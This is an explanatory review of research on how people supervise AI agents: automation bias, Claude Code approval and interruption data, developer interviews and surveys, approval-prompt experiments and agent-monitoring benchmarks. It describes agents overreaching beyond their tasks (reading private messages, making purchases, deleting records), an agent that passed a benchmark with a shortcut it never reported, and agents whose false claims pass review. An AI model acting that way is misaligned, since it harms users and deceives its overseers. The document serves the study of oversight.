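The clerk has also seen the agent make thousands of correct matches, which gives her a reason to look less closely. Researchers use "complacency" to mean reduced checking of a usually reliable system, and "automation bias" to mean the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

Parasuraman and Manzey published an influential review of automation complacency and automation bias in 2010, treating them as related problems of attention. *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (2016) cites it for the finding that automation bias leads to errors of omission and commission. A person makes an omission error when she does nothing because the system has raised no alarm, and a commission error when she follows the system into a wrong action. The clerk mainly risks omission errors, since the agent pays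 if she does nothing. The controller makes a commission error if she approves a forged invoice because the agent has marked it as matched.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes early aviation simulations in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions, and a study in which flawed computer output led doctors to miss cancers on mammograms. The software in these studies was far simpler than a current AI model.

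People can perform worse when automation fails if it has usually been reliable. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) summarizes an experiment on decisions about engaging a target. Reliable automation sped up people's decisions, but when it failed, their accuracy fell more than it did with less reliable automation. The drop was larger when the automation recommended a decision than when it only presented information. People did particularly badly the first time it failed, and could improve as they learned to rely on it less. This suggests that a clerk who has watched an agent process invoices for a year without error would be least prepared to catch its first mistake.

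A more recent experiment at Ohio State University gave people AI predictions about whether a patient was heading for a medical emergency. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports that more accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 per cent. Performance collapsed when the predictions were wrong, even if the accompanying data did not support them. The university puts the worst decline at over 100 per cent. That figure can't be the share of correct decisions lost, so the size of the effect is harder to interpret than its direction. The experiment extends the evidence for automation bias to newer predictive algorithms, but no patient was at risk and the algorithm only gave advice.

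People can also fail to intervene when the machine is already acting. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 per cent of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times. The experimenters staged the hazard, but the task was closer to supervising an AI agent than the one in the hospital study, because the car kept going unless the driver stopped it.

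The clerk does not have time to trace every payment to its delivery note, so it makes sense for her to check fewer of them. She is complacent only if she checks less than the risk justifies, and the company needs to know how much checking that is before it can call her complacent. It cannot judge this from her catch rate alone, because a clerk who checks a sensible sample will also miss failures outside it.

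### Losing track of what the machine is doing

To step in well, a supervisor also needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. When the clerk matched invoices herself, she learned through the work that a supplier was in a dispute or had delivered half an order. Now that the agent does the matching, she has to work this out from a screen, often after something has gone wrong.

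*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled data from 18 experiments to examine how the degree of automation affects routine performance, performance when the automation fails, and the operator's workload and awareness. The degree of automation rises as the machine does more within each stage of a task and as it takes over later stages, moving from gathering information towards deciding and acting. Johnson (2025) summarizes themixed results, writing that higher degrees of automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but they degrade situation awareness and recovery from failure.

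An agent that reads, matches, decides and pays is near the top of this scale, so the result seems to predict that its supervisor will find routine operation easy but handle an emergency badly. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can make such predictions for complex work. They argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from experimental data. They would rather study complex work directly and derive design principles from it.

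Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, also describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. For example, some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road. Some found mental workload to be worse than in manual driving, while others found it about the same. The 2014 meta-analysis is a good reason to test whether the clerk can take over from the agent, but it predates today's agents by a decade, and the manufacturer cannot use it to determine how long she would need.

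### The cases that are left over

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Because designers consider people unreliable, they automate as much of a task as they can. They leave the operator to do the parts they could not automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails. The operator therefore gets the rare, hard cases without the routine work that would have prepared her for them. Sterz and colleagues note that the irony persists with AI, because a system's overseers are often the same people whose imperfections it is meant to overcome.

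At the manufacturer, the agent handles 1,970 of the month's invoices and sends the clerk the 30 scans it cannot read. She also has to find the bad payments among those it handled. Suppose an update teaches the agent to reject crude forgeries, such as invoices with the wrong company name. Only the skilful forgeries will then reach the queue, and the clerk will find them harder to tell from good invoices. Her measured d′ will fall even though she reads invoices as well as before. A manager who compared her results before and after the update could easily conclude that she had stopped paying attention.

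Bainbridge argued from industrial experience and did not measure how often the argument holds. One part of it is that operators lose skill over months when they stop practising. Another is that automation leaves people the harder failures to catch. This would affect even a new employee on her first day, provided that the agent removes the easier failures first. It may not, since AI systems sometimes make errors that a person would find obvious.

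### When the system is better than its supervisor

Supervisors can also do harm by intervening too much. A 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues examined why highly reliable decision aids often lead to suboptimal performance. According to In-Mind's account of the finding, people usually make better decisions with help from a system that is more accurate than they are, but they still do worse than the system would alone. They override correct outputs as well as wrong ones because they usually have no good way to tell them apart.

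In-Mind reports the pattern in medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching, sports betting and the detection of fake reviews. It cites a study in which experienced radiologists diagnosed lung cancer from scans with about 60 per cent accuracy and an AI system reached 80 per cent. The finding therefore extends to modern AI, although several of the studies simulated the system's advice. In-Mind suggests that people want to contribute something, underestimate the system's accuracy and trust human judgment more. These explanations are plausible, but they seem to conflict with automation bias, in which people trust the system too much. The same person can trust a system both too much and too little if she cannot tell its good outputs from its bad ones, since she will accept some errors and reject some correct answers.

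An experiment on financial fraud closely resembles the clerk's work. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber had 36 people look for fraud, first alone and then with software that highlighted important sources of information. They told three groups that the software was 100, 90 or 80 per cent reliable and told a fourth group nothing. Only people who believed the software was perfect followed it systematically. People using the imperfect aids made less accurate decisions than the aids themselves. The participants were in a simulation and had to make every decision. The agent's decision stands if the clerk does nothing, which may make her less inclined to interfere than they were.

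Most of these studies also count correct decisions, but for payments the amount of money lost is a better measure. At her original criterion, the clerk increases the number of wrong decisions from the agent's 50 to about 508, but she reduces the loss from €400,000 to about €90,000.

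## How do people supervise AI agents in daily work?

People who use AI agents at work mostly decide for themselves what to watch and for how long, whereas in most research on missed failures an experimenter decides. Researchers have begun to record the choices people make at work. Software developers are the best-documented group because they adopted agents first. A coding agent reads and edits a project's files and runs commands, so it can delete data or expose a password as well as write bad code. The person who gives the agent a task usually supervises it too.

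### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

The largest study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), analyses records of real work from millions of interactions with agents that run on the company's Claude models. Some of the data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and cover whole sessions. The rest include a sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that customers built, which the company could not link into sessions. The researchers could not read the material because of privacy constraints, so they had Claude classify it and checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

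At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Users could interrupt it at any moment, and they could turn off the permission prompts by switching to full auto-approve, which moves a developer from in the loop to on the loop. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent.

Interruptions rose with experience too. Anthropic counts them per turn, which begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. People with about 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced people interrupted about 9 per cent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, before falling back somewhat.

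Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy. New users approve each of the agent's steps, so they rarely need to interrupt it, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and the company advises policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action.

### Is it a change of strategy?

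That reading assumes that the same people use auto-approve and interrupt the agent, but the published rates are averages over everyone with a given amount of experience. If users never interrupted in the 40 per cent of sessions on auto-approve and interrupted 15 per cent of turns in the other 60 per cent, the average would still be 9 per cent, assuming all sessions had the same number of turns. In that case, the people who had switched off the prompts would not be supervising the agent while it worked.

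People who interrupt more often per turn can still interrupt less often per action if each of their turns contains more actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that an instruction typically led to about five actions when it came from a novice and about 12 when it came from an expert. If new and long-standing users differed by as much, new users' 5 per cent rate would mean one interruption per 100 actions, and long-standing users' 9 per cent rate would mean one per 133. This is only an illustration, because the study rated how well people knew the task, not how long they had used the product.

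Experienced users may also be different kinds of people from beginners. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have disliked approval prompts from the start. Anthropic adds that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed beginners towards approving each step.

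Even when people really do change their habits, growing trust may not be the reason. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A developer with good reason to trust the agent and one who is tired of clicking would both turn the prompts off.

Claude read the sessions and inferred the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions had little to do with failure: users had enough help to carry on alone (7 per cent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 per cent) or had changed their requirements (5 per cent). An interruption therefore doesn't always mean that a user caught a failure, and the records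 do not show how many interruptions prevented harm.

Intervention counts are hard to interpret. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company takes this as a sign that people can safely intervene less, which is plausible. But it also takes more interruptions among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring, so it interprets both a fall and a rise favorably. The measures differ, and both interpretations could be right, but the counts can't confirm either one without some record of the failures people let through.

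Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it benefits if customers and regulators accept agents that ask permission less often. It published most of the caveats itself. There is no particular reason to doubt the basic rates, but the conclusion that experienced users still supervise effectively is much less certain.

### When the agent asks

The agent can also stop to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It usually stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent). It stopped to request approval or confirmation in only 11 per cent of cases.

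Anthropic calls these stops an important kind of oversight, but acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. The stops resemble what Gaube and colleagues call handover, so a supervisor who relies on them will still miss any failure the agent has not flagged.

People also contributed less to complex work in the other data set. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. However, some agents may have had human reviewers whom Anthropic could not observe.

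### The settings have changed since

The follow-up study, which covers October 2025 to April 2026, examines who makes the decisions. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Again, a model judged who made the decisions from transcripts. The study gives no new rates for auto-approval or interruption.

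Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. These figures can't be compared directly with the February figure of over 40 per cent, which covered experienced users and may have counted auto-approval differently.

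Users approved 97 per cent of prompts about single actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed. They may find more to dislike in a plan, or treat rejecting one as an ordinary part of drafting it. Still, the difference fits the finding that people do most of the planning themselves.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced step-by-step approval with an automated check as the default on its individual and team subscriptions. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Many new users will therefore never see the default that people in the February study were moving away from. If beginners start without approval prompts, they may also miss the practice in judging actions that earlier users got before turning the prompts off.

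### Four kinds of oversight work

Usage records show when people stop an agent, but not what they do beforehand to avoid having to stop it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about this in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 worked for the same company as the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight work.

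People start by setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, which Dhanorkar and colleagues call a priori control. One developer kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly improved a file that explained the project to the agent, and called it "the most important asset". Others left the default settings alone. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, and one had not even chosen the model, because another team had set up the agent.

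The next step is co-planning, in which developers draft a plan with the agent, question it, and divide the job into pieces small enough to test separately. If the agent still misunderstands the task, some developers write the crucial lines of code themselves. It is hard to know how much to specify. A developer may leave out a requirement that any colleague would take for granted, such as security, or spend so long explaining the task that it would have been quicker to do it.

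Real-time monitoring was rare. Most of the developers never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did only skimmed it. Developers noticed trouble from rough signs, such as a task taking unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because the tasks were small, so the agent soon finished and the developer could check the result.

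The developers talked most about post hoc review, which is checking the work after the agent finishes. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to explain it. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code. One spent quite a while trying to understand it just to make a very small change, such as adjusting a font size. When developers asked the agent to fix a mistake, they also had to review the work again, since the fix might have changed something else.

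These four categories partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work. They still show that a study of approvals and interruptions alone would miss much of the effort. The manufacturer's finance manager, who sets the payment agent's limits, would hardly appear in such a study.

### Rules of thumb

The developers could not review everything, so they relied on four rules of thumb. The table lists each rule with a failure it could let through.

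| Rule of thumb | What the developer checks | What could get through |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did what its plan said | The plan | A departure from the plan |
| Code that passes its tests is correct | The test results | An error that the tests do not cover |
| A quick look will reveal problems | Summaries, file names, a diagram | A mistake in plausible-looking work |
| The agent can be trusted on unfamiliar ground | Whether the work looks reasonable | A mistake that only an expert would recognize |

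One developer who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier released a feature in it after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same instructions and felt more confident when they agreed, but both agents can make the same mistake, particularly if they run on similar models.

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these rules are necessary adaptations because agents will always produce too much for anyone to check fully. That seems fair, but the rules share a weakness, which is that developers often judge the agent by evidence it produced itself. The agent helps write the plan, summarizes its changes and sometimes writes the tests. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. This would at least give the supervisor a check that does not depend on the agent,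 provided the tests covered everything that mattered.

The interviewees were experienced people in well-funded companies, and they described agents from the summer of 2025. Agents have since improved and now take on longer tasks, so the finding that developers seldom monitor them may be the first to become outdated. The interviews also can't show how often any rule of thumb failed, because a developer who missed an error might never have learned of it.

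### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A year later, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed a larger group of developers about similar habits. They ran the survey in August and September 2026, recruiting through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform. After removing incomplete, careless and suspicious answers, they kept 203 of 583 submissions. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States, and half used coding agents daily. The sample was not representative of developers, and the researchers did not claim it was.

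The survey separated reviewing code from approving actions. A developer can return to code later, whereas approving an action means predicting what a command will do, often in the middle of other work. About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other respondents. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

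Approving a request without close review can be harmless, for example when a developer approves a command that only lists the files in a folder. But 21 per cent of respondents often skipped close review when approving requests to read passwords or other sensitive files, and 36 per cent often did so for requests to use the internet or outside services. People who gave agents more autonomy tended to review such requests less closely, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate.

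Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. The difference persisted when the researchers accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey can't show what caused the difference, and knowing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. But the finding gives employers reason to doubt that warning developers about past incidents will be enough to make them review actions closely.

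Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 46 per cent worried that they would be held responsible for code they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like their own. By their own account, developers who approve such code lack what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access to it. Respondents agreed more strongly that they approved such code if they found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks, or to handle approval requests and other interruptions, but the correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.22). The question did not measure how often people did this or whether the code was faulty.

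How much autonomy developers gave agents depended more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities, such as testing or security work, accounted for 2.1 per cent. Most of the variation remained unexplained. Even so, if a company lets each developer choose the settings, similar work may receive very different supervision. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions.

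### How much watching is there?

The sources differ on how much people watch agents at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees rarely watched, but 57 per cent of the survey's respondents said they watched the output and intervened when needed. Anthropic infers from its interruption rates that users actively monitor agents. The tools and tasks changed between the interviews and the survey, and survey respondents may overstate their diligence. "Watching" could mean anything from reading each step to glancing at a window now and then.

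People can interrupt an agent without watching it closely. Someone can come back from lunch, see that the agent is still running and stop it. In Anthropic's sample, 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The developers in the interviews also treated a long running time as a sign of trouble. This is sensible, but it doesn't help them catch a wrong action that finishes on time.

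The survey and the usage records agree better on what people step in to correct. In the survey, 65 per cent intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54 per cent because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51 per cent because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Anthropic's most common category, missing context and corrections, also concerns keeping the agent on task. Much of what looks like safety supervision in the records may therefore be ordinary direction of work. The two overlap, since an agent that misunderstands its task can do damage, but people who do one well do not necessarily do the other well.

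### One fly for the group

Passi and Singh could examine an actual failure in the computational biology laboratory, where one agent used a single fruit fly to represent a whole group. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two studies are not fully independent. The laboratory's researchers were doing their real work, but that work was testing agents on prepared tasks. They ran the agents under set conditions and examined the outputs and logs afterwards, rather than watching continuously.

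The agent was meant to average the speeds of all the flies in a video, but it used only one fly and still passed. To see how, suppose five flies average 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 millimetres per second. The group's average is 10, and the benchmark accepts anything from 9 to 11. An agent that uses only the third fly gets exactly the right answer, while one that uses only the fifth gets 16 and fails. Running the agent again on the same video won't reveal the problem if it picks the same fly each time, but running it on a different video might. Even a correct average doesn't show that the fastest fly moved four times as fast as the slowest, which a biologist would want to know.

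Ryo, the project's lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." Comparing the output with the benchmark's known correct answer did not expose the shortcut, and most supervisors have no such answer to check against. Passing tests is therefore not enough to show that work is correct.

### A plot that a scientist can check

Ryo could make a useful check without reading every step. In another task, the agent had to decide when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Ryo showed Passi and Singh a graph of the positions of the left and right front legs over about two seconds. A fly's left and right front legs alternate when it walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines moved together, he would know at once that the agent had plotted the wrong thing or that the data had gone wrong earlier.

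A second graph showed a leg's speed, smoothed to remove jitter from the software that tracked the fly on video. A dotted line marked 20 millimetres per second. The analysis would count the leg as swinging above that speed and as on the ground below it. A more sophisticated method might classify the movements better, but Ryo could see this rule on the screen and judge whether the agent had applied it properly. Shading marked the periods when the fly was walking, because the labels are meaningless when it grooms itself or stands still.

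The graphs help Ryo because he knows how flies walk. They turn thousands of numbers into a pattern he can compare with what he knows, without relying on the agent's explanation of what it did. A screen that plotted each supplier's past payments and marked any change of bank account could help the clerk in a similar way, though it would be less useful to someone who did not know the suppliers.

The graphs can still fail to reveal an error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them may shift every label by one frame. The code still runs, the legs still alternate and the shaded periods look about right. A supervisor who knows about this error can check for it separately. Passi and Singh present the graphs as an example of real-time monitoring, but this team reviewed its runs afterwards. The case shows what a good display can reveal, but it doesn't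 show that anyone can use one to stop an agent in time.

The team also argued about how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions, a problem similar to the one the developers had faced. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones made it more expensive to run. The project's supervisor, Rachel, worried that detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the test. That matters less in ordinary use, where the user wants the right result and doesn't mind giving hints, though a user who must supply the whole method saves little work by using an agent.

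### How many failures do they catch?

These sources show that developers supervise agents largely by planning beforehand and checking afterwards, that experienced users more often work without approval prompts, and that many people approve work they have not fully examined. The evidence is strongest for software, where a developer can often run the code to see whether it works. In law, medicine or finance, checking the result may take as much expertise as producing it, and Anthropic cautions that people in these fields may change their habits more slowly or in other ways.

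None of the sources measures a catch rate, the share of failures that a supervisor stops. Anthropic's interruption figures would be identical for two developers with very different catch rates. Suppose each runs an agent for 1,000 turns, 60 of which contain a failure, and interrupts 90 turns, which matches the 9 per cent rate among experienced users. One developer stops 54 of the failures, or 90 per cent, while the other stops six, or 10 per cent, because most of her interruptions concern slow progress or changes of mind.

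To distinguish them, someone would have to determine independently which turns contained failures, including turns nobody interrupted. Interviews and surveys can't provide this because people can't report failures they didn't notice. The biology laboratory comes closest because its researchers know the right answers and inspect the agents' steps, but they score the agents, not their supervisors. The fruit-fly case shows that a list of correct outputs would not be enough, because approving that result would have counted as a success for the supervisor.

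## Do approval prompts and review screens stop harmful actions?

Refusing an approval prompt can prevent harm altogether, because the agent has not yet acted. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of these prompts. The company cites the figure when describing approval fatigue, but it does not by itself prove that people click without looking.

### What a 93 per cent approval rate leaves open

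Most requests may deserve approval. A coding agent asks before it runs a project's tests or installs a package the project already lists, and a careful developer would allow both. If 7 per cent of requests were bad and she refused only those, she would approve 93 per cent. If only 1 per cent were bad, the same approval rate would mean she refused at least six good requests in every hundred.

As with interruptions, measuring the catch rate, the share of bad requests that users refuse, requires an independent check. Reviewers would judge a random sample of requests without knowing how users had answered them. Suppose they checked 1,000 requests, of which users had refused 70, and found 30 that users should have refused. If users had refused six of those 30, their catch rate would be 20 per cent, and their other 64 refusals would be false alarms. If only one request in 1,000 were bad, reviewers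 would need to read about 100,000 requests to find 100 bad ones. Recording how long each prompt stayed open would show whether people had time to read it, but not whether they judged it well.

Other evidence also suggests that attention slips. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity, like Anthropic, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 25.2 per cent of survey respondents described their attention as limited or declining. Experienced Claude Code users also turn approval prompts off more often than beginners do. But none of this measures how many bad requests people approve, which would require a researcher to know in advance which requests are bad.

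### An agent that does more than its user asked

In an August 2026 experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The assistant organized their email and calendar, got them to the airport and finished the plans for a trip. It proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond anything the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. No real accounts or money were involved.

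Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- Approval: the participant allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
- Automated review: an AI model allowed eight actions by itself and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones.
- Advance rules: before the day began, the participant chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

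Yan preregistered the exclusion criteria, main outcomes and statistical models before collecting data, and kept 113 of the 121 complete submissions. People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach.

| | Approval | Automated review | Advance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

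Advance rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), after adjustment for the particular actions and their order. Only the gap with approval remained statistically significant under a stricter correction for multiple comparisons that Yan added afterwards. People completed nearly all the necessary actions under every arrangement. Two preregistered predictions in favour of advance rules also failed. The rules did not reliably save time compared with approval, and they did not match people's earlier stated preferences better than automated review did.

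Yan randomly assigned only the initial recruits, and later added people to the advance-rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. The late recruits did not create the gap between rules and approval, which was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2) in the initial randomized sample of 94. The interval is wide because only 16 people in that sample had rules.

### Why the rules protected so little

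The explanation comes from exploratory analyses, which Yan did not preregister. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant asked them before taking most overreaching actions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically. The table shows the share of prompts that participants approved for each action.

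| Action beyond the task | Approval | Automated review | Advance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
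| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column looks worse than it should because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the people answering were the more permissive ones. This cannot explain the main result, which counts actions stopped by a "never" rule as blocked. The experiment can't show why people who had written rules approved more, but perhaps they felt they had already been careful.

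Banning actions that involved private information would have blocked only overreach, since both actions in that category were overreach, yet only ten of the 35 people with rules banned it. They could not have known this about the category when they wrote their rules. If all 35 had banned it and everything else had stayed the same, the group would have blocked 54 per cent of overreach, still less than the approval group blocked. The other three categories mixed necessary actions with overreach, so a ban on spending would have cancelled the necessary airport ride along with the lounge pass.

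### Were those approvals mistakes?

People in the approval group allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40 per cent. That is high for people whose only job was to judge the assistant's actions, but it overstates the harm. One of the actions, calling an airport to confirm a flight, was harmless, and the figure falls to 32 per cent without it. Users can also extend the task when they respond to a prompt. Someone who decides that $12 insurance is a good idea has authorized it, even though she did not think of it first.

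A third of the group let an assistant permanently delete a work record that nobody had asked it to touch, which is harder to explain. Before the task, participants in the advance-rules group said which actions the assistant should never take, yet they still approved 24 of the 56 prompts that concerned those actions. They may have reconsidered or been less attentive.

The approval group spent about eight seconds on each prompt. People may take longer when the bank account is their own, which would make the 40 per cent figure too high for real life. But seven of the 18 actions were overreach, a far higher share than most supervisors see, and people tend to miss more failures when failures are rare. The figure could therefore be too high or too low. The experiment gives better evidence for how the three arrangements rank than for how often people approve overreach at work.

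Participants reported high control under all three arrangements, and their ratings did not differ reliably. A company therefore could not have learned which permission settings protected its staff by surveying them about those settings.

### Clearer screens and greater confidence

A person who reviews an agent's finished work usually gets a trace, a record of the agent's steps with explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces. The agent operated a web browser through Magentic-UI, a research interface that lets people edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Each study used staged tasks and had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

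In the opening study, people used the ordinary interface. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right figure. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

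The researchers then tried three summaries of the trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. People recognized 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the manufacturer's payment agent would have the same weakness, because looking up the supplier, matching the order and comparing the amounts would look reasonable even if the invoice were forged.

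The last study compared the ordinary trace with a new screen that linked the checklist to the detailed steps. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four on each screen, and half the answers were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published percentages and averages from which the counts can be reconstructed.

| | Ordinary trace | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
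| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The share of errors people caught did not change. Overall accuracy rose by two judgments because people rejected two fewer correct answers. They found errors about 40 seconds faster on average, but with so few participants, the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. The evidence for a rise in confidence among people who missed an error is slightly stronger, though its interval only just excludes zero.

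The screen may have caused some of this confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't. At the manufacturer, a tick beside "supplier verified" would reassure the clerk without giving her new evidence. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the screens.

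*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a better result for another interface. Eight people using it answered questions about agent runs faster, and their accuracy rose from 80 to 93 per cent. But the questions were about what the agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. A reviewer could answer such questions correctly and still miss a harmful action, such as a payment to a forger's account.

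People seem to check an agent's work more carefully when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, because they made only generic checks or misread the evidence. In interviews before the tasks, one person recalled that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". This helps when an agent fails openly, but harmful actions often finish without a visible error, as when an agent pays a forger.

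### Can software point out the choices that matter?

A screen might help more if it drew attention to the few decisions that deserve a person's judgment. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test whether AI models can find them in software work. It contains 300 cases of three kinds:

- The researchers removed requirements from a project's specification, and the model had to identify what the code did that the specification no longer covered.
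- They changed the code so that it departed from its specification but still passed the existing tests. One example replaced a score for exact matches with a score for similar meaning.
- They took real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The model saw only the record up to that point and had to name the decision that the user should have checked.

In the real sessions, the eight models tested pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of cases when they read the raw record. The range rose to 37 to 61 per cent when Sun and colleagues grouped the evidence by activity and linked it to its source. The models did worse on long records, where a supervisor most needs help. For three of the models, the average with the raw record fell from 67 per cent on the shortest third of sessions to 42 per cent on the longest third.

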